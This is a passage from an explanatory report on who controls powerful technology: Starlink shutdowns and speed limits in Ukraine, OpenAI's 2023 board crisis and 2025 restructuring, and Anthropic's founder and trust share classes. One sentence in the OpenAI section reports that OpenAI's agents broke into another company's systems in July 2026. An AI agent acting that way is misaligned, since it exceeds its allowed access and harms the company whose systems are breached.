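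Civilian officials used Starlink to reach government data stored in the cloud. Soldiers used it to talk to their commanders, watch video from drones and aim artillery. Russia found it harder to jam or attack than older satellite services, and no competitor offered a comparable service. By 2025 SpaceX owned about two-thirds of all active satellites.

SpaceX donated the first terminals, but governments soon paid for many more. Ukraine had received over 50,000 by April 2025. Poland bought about half of them and paid their subscriptions, at a cost of some $89 million. Germany and the United States also contributed. The American aid agency, USAID, bought 1,508 terminals in one batch of 5,175, and SpaceX supplied the rest. A draft agreement for that batch barred military use, according to LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2025), which relays a review by the agency's inspector general. After delivery, USAID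 never set clear conditions or tracked the terminals. Ukrainian officials acknowledged that their forces used Starlink in combat.

SpaceX ran the network regardless of who paid. It could switch off service in a chosen area, a technique called geofencing. It could also disconnect terminals moving above a certain speed, including those mounted on drones.

### The refusal over Crimea

In September 2022 Ukraine planned to attack Russian warships at Sevastopol, in Crimea, which Russia had invaded and annexed in 2014. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable coverage there. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage, and that he had turned down a Ukrainian request to provide it. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed.

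According to the correction, Musk refused to provide coverage rather than disabling it. Disabling it would have taken away a service that the attackers were counting on, whereas refusing left things as they were. Either way, he kept Starlink out of the attack because he feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. Copp (2023) points out in *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?* that Musk had no military contract at the time and was providing terminals for free.

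### The reported shutdown near Kherson

In July 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had told a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut Starlink coverage in areas that included the southern city of Kherson and part of Donetsk province. Ukrainian troops were retaking territory around Kherson at the time. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Reuters cited three people familiar with the order. One dated the shutdown to 30 September 2022, and the other two put it at around then.

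A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said the blackout stopped troops from surrounding a Russian position at Beryslav. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connections, and artillery units struggled to hit targets. Ukraine later took Beryslav and Kherson, so the outage only delayed the advance.

The evidence for the outage is stronger than the evidence for the order. Two named people who were in southern Ukraine, a military signals specialist and a drone expert, described losing their connections, although one recalled an outage of several hours and the other an outage of several days. Neither could say why. The claim that Musk gave the order comes from the three anonymous sources, who believed he feared nuclear escalation. Reuters could not establish his reason or how long the shutdown lasted.

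Musk did not respond to Reuters, but he had written in March 2025, "We would never do such a thing." A SpaceX spokesperson called the report inaccurate without identifying an error. People still confuse the two episodes. For example, in a letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026), the Democratic senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons cited Reuters' report on Kherson as their source for earlier restrictions near Crimea.

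### What the Pentagon bought in 2023

In October 2022 Musk complained that SpaceX could not fund Starlink in Ukraine indefinitely, then announced a day later that the service would continue for free. In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink for drone attacks and had never intended it for offensive purposes.

The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it was buying Starlink services for Ukraine but withheld the scope and price for security reasons, according to Novinky's *Pentagon nakupuje služby Starlinku pro Ukrajinu*. Quilty Space, a research firm, has valued the agreement at $537 million. RMF24's *Starlinki w rękach Rosjan?* reports that two House Democrats later disclosed that the Pentagon had bought 400 to 500 terminals for Ukraine that June, a small addition to the thousands already there.

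The contract made the American government a paying customer, so SpaceX might have been in breach if it had stopped the service, whereas a donor can generally stop giving. Neither side has published the terms that would settle whether stopping was a breach, and SpaceX still operated the satellites and the software.

In September 2023 Frank Kendall, the secretary of the Air Force, was still asking for assurances that commercial systems would be available in wartime. He said that without those assurances the systems were convenient in peacetime but the military could not rely on them in war. Copp writes that before the Crimea refusal there had been no focus on whether contracts should require suppliers to accept that the military might use their services in combat.

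Starshield, a version of Starlink SpaceX built for governments and armed forces, was supposed to reduce this dependence on one owner. A congressional aide told the Associated Press that Starshield was created partly because of worry about Musk's control of Starlink, according to ETV Bharat's *Pentagon Watchdog Tells Lawmakers It Won't Investigate Starlink Slowdowns To Ukraine* (2026).

### The speed limit of 2026

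In mid-October 2026 Ukrainian drones carrying Starlink terminals began losing their connections above about 161 km/h. That left Ukraine's interceptors too slow to catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones, which fly at about 600 km/h. LB.ua's *Швидкість Starlink для окупованої території України залишається обмеженою* (2026) reports that terminals in a neighbouring EU country still worked above 180 km/h, which suggests that somebody had set the limit specifically for Ukraine. Shaheen and Coons say the restrictions lasted from 13 to 24 October and count nearly 4,000 Russian aerial attacks in that period. It is hard to know how many of those attacks faster interceptors would have stopped.

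President Donald Trump was then pressing Ukraine to stop striking Russian oil refineries, and blamed the strikes for high fuel prices. Officials and journalists gave conflicting accounts of who had ordered the limit. IBTimes UK's *'He Put It Back'* compares several of these accounts.

| Date in October | Source | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Musk | The US military, and ultimately the president, decide any limits on Starshield |
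| 15 | Reuters, citing US and Western officials | Somebody inside the White House gave the order |
| 16 | Trump | Probably neither he nor Musk |
| 20 | Pete Hegseth, defence secretary | SpaceX could impose limits under its terms of service |
| 20 | *Wall Street Journal*, citing US officials and others | Musk ordered the slowdown |
| 21 | Marco Rubio, secretary of state | Decisions about Starlink access belong to SpaceX |

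Some of these accounts could be true together. iDNES.cz's *Musk Trumpovi navrhl omezit Starlink, tvrdí zdroje. Reakce Evropy ho ale vyděsila* relays a report in *The Telegraph* that cited four sources, also anonymous, for a version in which Musk proposed the limit, Trump agreed and the Pentagon applied it.

On 24 October, as full speeds returned, Musk wrote that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using it for offensive drone strikes, adding, "That loophole was closed last week." He did not say who had closed it, according to KJZZ's *Musk says SpaceX did restrict Starlink* (2026), and he maintained that Starshield was a matter for the government. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, replied that commercial terminals in Ukraine work only at speeds up to 70 to 90 km/h and could not guide long-range strikes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Musk says SpaceX throttled Starlink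 as Ukraine speeds return* (2026). His figures are hard to reconcile with a post ten days earlier in which Fedorov thanked Musk as Starlink service returned at speeds up to 160 km/h.

Ukraine reported the limit again on 12 November, this time along the front and over occupied territory. The Kyiv Independent's *US Democrats direct Musk to preserve records on Ukraine's Starlink restriction* reports that SpaceX told the news site Axios nothing had changed. But Zelensky said the company's representatives had blamed a "technical issue" in talks with his defence ministry, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Starshield speed restrictions in TOT continue for 7th day, affecting Ukraine's operations*. He rejected that explanation because daily tests had found the same limit throughout those areas.

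On 1 December, NATO officials said they could not work out who was making the decisions. According to Voice of America's *Рубіо*, Rubio said the next day that the Starshield contracts were not yet final and the system was not in operation. His statement is hard to reconcile with Musk's claim that the government controls Starshield, or with Ukraine's reports of using it.

### Who could have stopped these decisions

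In 2022 the US government had no military contract to enforce, and Musk held enough votes that SpaceX's other shareholders had little power over him. The government had indirect leverage, since SpaceX needs federal licences and by 2025 held about $22 billion in federal contracts. But the government also depended on SpaceX. During a quarrel with Trump in 2025, Musk threatened to decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, and before he withdrew the threat, NASA's lawyers felt they had to consider whether it amounted to notice of termination. By 2026, if Musk's description of Starshield is right, the president and the military could set or remove Starshield's limits.

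American officials knew of Musk's fears in September 2022 because he spent weeks talking to them privately, and some shared his concern about a nuclear response. It is less clear whether they knew what he would do. When Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon during the Kherson outage, they got few explanations, and the public did not learn of the alleged order for almost three years. In 2026 Trump and Musk discussed the slowdown before it happened, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Geo News' *Musk's Starlink slowdown hampered Ukraine's drone operations, WSJ reports* (2026), but Ukraine received no warning.

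There is no public evidence that an American official tried to reverse either decision in 2022. In 2026 the *Journal* reported that Trump called Musk on 21 October and urged him to lift the limits. Trump has not confirmed the call, but he said afterwards that Musk "put it back". If the report is right, the president stopped the restriction after about a week, much faster than any government restrained the East India Company or Standard Oil. He may also have approved the restriction in the first place.

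On 15 October nine senators, four of them Republicans, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine. He declined, calling the disruptions a contractual matter for the Air Force and Space Force, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). Those two services oversee the contract with SpaceX, so he left the question to officials whose own role was in doubt.

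The October restoration lasted nineteen days. On 13 November Shaheen and Coons told Musk to preserve SpaceX's records from 1 September onward and answer their questions by the end of the month. As members of the minority party, they could not compel him to reply. Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027, which will give them the power to issue subpoenas. UNN's *Congress is preparing an investigation into slowing of Musk's Starshield for Ukraine* reports that Coons is likely to chair the Senate committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming chairs have promised oversight of Musk and Starlink. An inquiry could establish who gave the orders, but it would come too late to affect the October restrictions.

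The Federal Communications Commission could also act. UA.News' *Ukrainian groups urge FCC to reject SpaceX spectrum application* reports that two Ukrainian-American organisations and a third group have asked it to stop SpaceX acquiring more radio spectrum, at least until Congress has finished investigating. Nobody could bring an equivalent petition over a frontier developer's training runs, because they need no licence.

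### Whether an owner may decline

Musk wrote in an October 2026 post that letting Ukraine use Starlink for offensive action would be "inappropriate for a commercial company" (Antena 3, *Elon Musk dă vina pe Administrația Trump pentru restricționarea Starlink în Ucraina*, 2026). There is a respectable case for that view. A private citizen has no general duty to help with an attack because a foreign government asks, and no American voter had approved a strike on Sevastopol. SpaceX also had to consider its own safety. In September 2022 Russia warned at the United Nations that commercial satellites used in the war could become legitimate targets.

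Musk's critics object that an unelected person was deciding a matter of war. Martha Lane Fox, a member of Britain's House of Lords, complained that his "whims" could dictate access to vital infrastructure. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Ranking Member Shaheen, Senator Coons Demand Elon Musk Preserve Documents* (2026), Shaheen and Coons argue that critical capabilities must not face "unilateral disruption without government authorization and accountability". A customer turned down by an arms maker can usually buy elsewhere, but Ukraine had no comparable network, so Musk's refusal shaped the fighting as much as his consent would have. He has acknowledged how much depends on him, writing in October 2026 that the Ukrainian front would "collapse immediately" without Starlink.

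The defence is persuasive for Crimea, where Musk declined to add a service he had not promised. It is much weaker for Kherson, if Reuters is right, because soldiers were already relying on the signal and lost it without warning during an operation. It hardly covers the 2026 limits, which slowed drones that were defending cities and using a network several governments were paying for. The Polish and German foreign ministers protested as customers.

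An owner can keep the right to refuse service under public control if he has to use that right before anyone's life depends on the service. A contract could list the uses the company will not support, as some AI companies' terms do for military work, and require notice before any change. It could also name the official who can order the service restored. Kendall asked for roughly this kind of assurance in 2023. If the Pentagon obtained it, it did not prevent the events of 2026 or make clear who was to blame for them.

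## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the company's restructuring

OpenAI, which Elon Musk helped found in 2015, began under the control of a nonprofit board that owed no duty to investors and could dismiss the company's chief executive. This was nearly the opposite of the arrangement at SpaceX, where Musk holds enough votes that no director or shareholder could easily have overruled him about Starlink. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, but he had his job back five days later. About a year after that, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for changes, and in October 2025 they accepted a restructuring in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

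### The original design

OpenAI started as a nonprofit research laboratory with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Musk and other backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI had received only $133 million by 2021.

OpenAI needed far more money than that for computing, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money and give employees a share of the profits. Investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit, so the charity would receive much of the gain if AGI made OpenAI extremely valuable.

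The nonprofit also controlled the company that managed the subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had promised about $12 billion more by January 2023, but its stake carried no votes. OpenAI's rules barred most of the nonprofit's directors from owning any part of the subsidiary, and directors who did could not vote on certain matters where they had a conflict of interest. The directors' duty was to the mission, and they could decide against the investors, who could not vote to replace them.

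Altman also had no shares to defend himself with, because he had declined to take any. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* reports that he now regrets this, and that his co-founder Greg Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026. The bylaws let a simple majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without a meeting or a warning, so on paper few founders running a company of this size were easier to dismiss.

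The members of OpenAI's nonprofit board chose their own successors, so the structure gave the public no control over the company. It let this small group restrain investors and executives.

### 17 to 22 November 2023

Three directors left during 2023 and nobody replaced them, leaving a board of six. Two were Altman and Brockman, the chair. The others were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a strategy director at a research centre on technology and security. Those four voted to dismiss Altman.

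OpenAI's board told Sam Altman that it was firing him on a video call at about noon in California on Friday 17 November 2023, minutes before the decision took effect. Its public statement said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board and that it no longer had confidence in him, but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, the largest investor, had almost no notice. The board also removed Greg Brockman as its chair. He resigned from the company within hours, and three senior researchers resigned after him.

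By Saturday several investors, including Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital, were reportedly seeking Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign and reinstate him, according to The Verge, but let a deadline pass without doing so. Investors drew up a list of possible new directors that included Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive. The New Yorker later reported that Altman campaigned from his San Francisco house to be reinstated, with help from lawyers, a communications consultant and the chief executive of Airbnb.

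On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, mediated. Murati and other executives wanted a new board. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, formerly of the streaming company Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Two other candidates had reportedly turned them down, and Dario Amodei had refused to discuss a deal that might have merged OpenAI with Anthropic. Dozens of employees announced they were leaving.

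Microsoft said on Monday that Altman and Brockman would join it to run a new AI research team. The same day 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or 97%, signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board resigned. The letter said that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed it too, and apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal.

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and Altman returned on Wednesday 22 November. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Taylor became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers took the third seat. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. He rejoined the board when the investigation ended in March 2024.

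### The directors' reasons and the law firm's review

Toner explained the decision publicly in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information from the board, including the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said two executives had described "psychological abuse" by Altman and had supplied screenshots to support their complaints. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Sutskever and others had compiled, at the board's request, a dossier of about 70 pages alleging that Altman showed a consistent pattern of lying.

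If these accounts are right, the board had the authority to block Altman's decisions but often did not know about them in time. Outside directors meet occasionally and rely on managers for most of what they learn. A chief executive who controls that information can weaken the board's oversight without breaking any voting rules.

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review that Altman had accepted. In March 2024, OpenAI announced the firm's findings that his behaviour "did not mandate removal" and that the old board had acted within its discretion. These findings are compatible because a board may dismiss an executive without being obliged to. They are hard to assess because OpenAI released no written report. According to The New Yorker, Altman recalled that the new directors had received the details orally, but somebody involved disputed that.

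Neither side is neutral, since Toner lost her seat in the dispute and the directors who received WilmerHale's findings held theirs because of the deal that brought Altman back. They disagree about whether the dismissal was wise or fair, but both accept that the four directors had the legal power to dismiss him.

### Why the dismissal did not hold

The directors had legal control of OpenAI, and no court overturned the dismissal. They reversed it because they could not make the employees stay, and the company was worth little without them.

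The employees had several reasons to want Altman back. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation that January. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned. Many employees also seem to have believed in him, or to have found the board's one-sentence explanation insulting. Toner said others feared retaliation if they did not support him. Nobody can separate these motives now, and when 97% of a workforce has signed a letter, the rest are under pressure to sign it too.

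Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to resign credible. Employees who resigned on Friday would have had to look for work, but by Monday they could move together, with Altman, to a company that already supplied OpenAI's computing. Microsoft therefore had a lot of influence over who ran OpenAI, although it had no vote on the board.

By Monday the directors were likely to lose control of the technology whether or not they reinstated the chief executive. A board that answered only to a mission might in theory have let the company collapse rather than take back a chief executive it distrusted. But its employees would then have continued the same work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit above them and no cap on profits.

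The board also made mistakes that another board might avoid. It had no lasting successor ready, surprised the company's most important partner, and published no evidence, even though Sutskever had collected a good deal. Boards dismiss founders fairly often, and the dismissals last, so the episode does not prove that nobody could have removed Altman. It does show that his power, unlike Musk's at SpaceX, had little to do with votes. Much of it came from employees' willingness to leave with him, which would matter less if AI could do their jobs.

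### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, abolish the profit cap and end the nonprofit's control of it. In return, the nonprofit would receive shares and use them to fund charitable work in areas such as science and education. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to attract more investment, and that a richer charity would serve the mission better.

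The open letter *Not For Private Gain*, which former employees supported, objected to the restructuring. It argued that the nonprofit could do more for its mission by controlling a company that might build AGI than by owning any number of its shares. Directors of a public benefit corporation have wide freedom in how they balance its purpose against returns, and the controlling shareholders have much influence over the result. On this view, selling control would defeat the nonprofit's purpose even at a good price.

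Eyes On OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, distrusted OpenAI's existing nonprofit and wanted the attorneys general to transfer its assets to an independent one. Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that began as a nonprofit, was a precedent. After it moved its assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s, it gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*.

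In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI rejected the criticism and accused a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. It also subpoenaed six nonprofits that had opposed the restructuring. The nonprofits called the subpoenas an attempt to silence them.

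OpenAI had already dropped the most contested part of its plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control when it sent the letter in May 2025. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* reprints a statement in which Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. She had an interest in claiming credit, and OpenAI was also facing public criticism and a lawsuit from Musk. Still, the two officials had more leverage than any other opponent, because they supervised the charity and could have asked a court to block the transaction.

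OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit with its headquarters and assets in California, so both states had authority over it. Delaware Attorney General Jennings reviewed the proposal for more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The board had dismissed Altman without warning, but OpenAI could not complete the restructuring that way. State officials knew of the plan well in advance, had the power to object, and used it to change the plan.

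### The powers the Foundation kept

The attorneys general of California and Delaware announced on 28 October 2025 that they would not oppose the restructuring. OpenAI's subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with the nonprofit, contains California's terms, and Delaware's statement contains similar ones.

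| Subject | The Foundation's power | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The power lasts while the Foundation holds special "Class N" shares, which its board may choose to give up |
| Mission and ownership | The company needs its written approval to change the mission, sell material assets or create most new kinds of share with a vote on directors | There are exceptions for one class of shares, including those issued in acquisitions |
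| Safety and security | Its Safety and Security Committee has an effective right to approve the company's actions | A separate contract, which OpenAI has not published, sets out the right |
| Releases of models | The committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it | The committee has to learn of the risk and decide to act |

The company's charter also requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide matters of safety or security. On other matters they can weigh the mission against profit, like the directors of any public benefit corporation. The rule's effect therefore depends on which decisions count as safety decisions. Training a more capable model, for example, could be a commercial matter, a safety matter or both.

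The committee's role covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could in principle review internal deployment. The memorandum mentions halting releases but not halting a training run. The committee's general right of approval might also allow it to halt training, but only the unpublished contract could settle this.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He is entitled to attend every meeting of the company's board and to receive the information its directors regularly get. This access addresses one weakness of the 2023 board, which relied heavily on what Altman chose to tell it. OpenAI also agreed that, within a year, at least one more director would serve only on the Foundation's board.

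The attorneys general took few powers to act directly. OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The company's senior staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and the company must publish a report on its mission every year. He cannot order OpenAI to withhold a model. If OpenAI breaks the agreement, he can take the company to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither party can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

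### The Foundation's stake

The Foundation received about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also received rights to further shares. In its first tax filing since the restructuring, it valued its equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and those rights at $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

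By 2026 new investment had reduced the Foundation's share to about 22.5% and Microsoft's to 23.3%. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which gave the new investors about a seventh of the company and reduced everyone else's percentage by about the same proportion. Taking a seventh off the Foundation's earlier 26% leaves roughly 22.3%, close to the reported figure. In November OpenAI raised another $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which would reduce the share only slightly. At that valuation, a 22.5% share is worth about $280 billion.

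The Foundation's falling percentage reduces its share of any future gains, but not its right to appoint directors, which comes with its Class N shares. It also lost its claim to all profits above the old cap. At a cap of 100 times, $13 billion of investment could have earned $1.3 trillion before the nonprofit received any surplus. Its stake is probably worth more than that claim in most ordinary futures, but much less if OpenAI builds AGI and captures an enormous part of the economy, which is the future the cap's designers had in mind.

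### How the terms have worked so far

Kolter testified in May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had resisted. This is the best evidence that the committee has some effect. However, its power to halt releases predates the settlement, and it is unclear from his testimony when the two delays happened.

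Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that grew out of the open letter, checked OpenAI's compliance with each term of the settlement in September. It judged or presumed OpenAI compliant with most of them. Its main worry was that the Foundation might lack the people and the independence to use its powers. Everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had appointed two new directors in July, each to both boards, and had not yet named the second Foundation-only director it was required to name by late October. The Foundation had no chief executive, and the campaign found no public sign of staff working to oversee the company.

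At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. He may have meant only that the company employs the safety researchers, but his description still fits poorly with an agreement that gives the Foundation the final say on safety. The campaign could not establish whether the committee had known of the warning signs before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

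These critics opposed the restructuring from the start, and some of their complaints are about a lack of public disclosure rather than misconduct. Directors who know the company well may also supervise it better than strangers would. But the overlap between the boards is a serious problem for anyone who hopes the Foundation will overrule the company, because nearly all the people deciding for the Foundation in a dispute would already have made the company's decision.

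OpenAI plans to list on the stock market, possibly in 2027, which would test the arrangement again. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contract would remain in force after the listing.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024 and brought claims against Microsoft. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and accused the defendants of "stealing a charity" by building a for-profit business on it. His claims included breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

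OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk, who had founded xAI in 2023, was trying to sabotage a competitor. In early 2018 he had proposed taking control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging it into his car company, Tesla, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused, and he left the board that year. This history makes it hard to believe that he objected to a for-profit OpenAI in principle, but it does not settle whether the defendants misused a charity's assets.

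The main issue at trial was whether Musk had sued in time. The law allowed three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so he could not recover for harms before August 2021 on the first claim or before August 2022 on the second. The cutoff for his third claim was November 2021. Musk said he had not understood the extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023. OpenAI replied that someone who had been so close to the company should have known much earlier.

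On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed his claims. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* reports that Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. An appeal reached the Ninth Circuit that summer in a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

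Musk is right that the court did not decide whether OpenAI had wronged the charity. The time limits on such claims are reasonable, since a company and its investors need to know at some point that their arrangements are safe from challenge. But they also allow a charity to change gradually until it is too late to challenge the early steps. OpenAI's subsidiary took its first outside investment in 2019, but the stakes did not become obvious to the public until ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

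### Binding terms or a charity's retreat

The settlement can be seen as a success for public officials. OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control, but two elected attorneys general got the company to preserve that control and accept 20 written commitments. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a "substantial improvement" on the first plan. This praise carries some weight because it came from an opponent. The terms have so far lasted more than a year, compared with five days for the board's dismissal of Altman.

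The restructuring can also look like a charity giving way to commercial pressure. OpenAI said it needed investment, and it removed the profit cap. The nonprofit accepted a fixed stake, which is diluted whenever the company sells new shares. Bonta approved the restructuring after a heavy lobbying campaign, according to Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025). The opening of his agreement lists the thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year that OpenAI brings to California, and the first term keeps the headquarters there. A state that wants to keep an employer has a reason to go easy on it, as British ministers did with the East India Company because of the Treasury's income from Bengal.

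OpenAI's nonprofit board tried to impose its judgment on the company in November 2023, and Kolter's committee has since delayed models. One critic, Weissman, therefore overstated the case in telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. A fairer criticism is that the Foundation has yet to win a serious conflict with the company. Delaying a release for more tests is much easier than dismissing a chief executive whom employees and investors support, or refusing a model that the company needs to sell.

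The settlement seems to have preserved the nonprofit's legal control fairly well but given up the nonprofit's claim to the largest possible profits. It did little about the reasons the 2023 board lost. Employees can still leave, investors have far more money at risk than they did then, and the Foundation's wealth now rises with the company's valuation. One improvement is that an elected official would get three weeks' notice if the Foundation's directors tried to surrender their powers, and could go to court.

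That protection exists only because OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI did not, so no attorney general oversees a charitable mission governing those companies or could have demanded similar terms from them.

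## Anthropic's founders and trust, and shareholders' votes at other AI companies

Anthropic has no charity above it. Its seven co-founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, used special classes of shares to divide power between themselves and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company describes this structure as novel on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus.

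SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet have simpler arrangements: one or two people hold most of the votes. At all four companies, outside investors can own most of the business and still lose every vote. Nvidia, which designs many of the chips these companies use, has no controlling shareholder. Its directors were free to remove their chief executive in November 2026, but he returned within two weeks.

### Five classes of share

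An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on a company's profits and a vote on who runs it. Anthropic has five classes of share, and only Class A gives its owners both.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven founders own (a single share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
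| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The general vote covers almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of any director the trust does not choose. New share issues cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say in how the group votes, and all seven have pledged to give away 80%.

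Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust elects four directors, and Class F and Class A shareholders elect the other three, who include Dario and Daniela Amodei, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Class F outvotes Class A, so in practice the founders choose all three, and an investor who bought every share on sale to the public could not elect any directors.

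The founders' Class F share was a late addition. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of seven drafts of the prospectus, found that the first draft had no such share and left control with the trust. The founders had never had extra votes before. People familiar with the plan told The Information, in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, that it was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

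### What a tenth of the public shares would buy

An investor who bought a tenth of the Class A shares would have 4.99% of the general vote, because Class A shares together carry 49.9%. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Reuters expected the whole company to be worth $1.5 trillion, so this stake might cost around $100 billion. Any four of the seven founders could still outvote the investor ten times over, because a majority of the founders directs all of the remaining 50.1%, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

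The founders also own Class A shares. Their holdings, which Financial Express lists from the amended prospectus, add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. Anthropic has put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. On those figures, the founders own about a tenth of the company and have at least 55% of the general vote.

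The investor would have more influence if the founders disagreed, because the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes when no majority of founders can agree. If three founders supported a proposal, three opposed it and one abstained, while Class A shareholders favoured it by 60 to 40, the founders' 50.1% would also split 60 to 40 and the proposal would pass. The investor's tenth of Class A would then determine about 10% of the total vote, twice its usual share.

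The founders' majority has no expiry date, but it lapses if their joint company, Founder LLC, has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, expects the lapse to come well after the "singularity" that Anthropic anticipates, the point when AI advances too fast for people to follow. If he is right, public investors will not have a majority of votes when the most important decisions arise.

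Shareholders would not gain control quickly after Class F is gone. Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only about a third of the board in any year. The trust would still elect a majority of the directors.

### Who chooses the trustees, and who can overrule them

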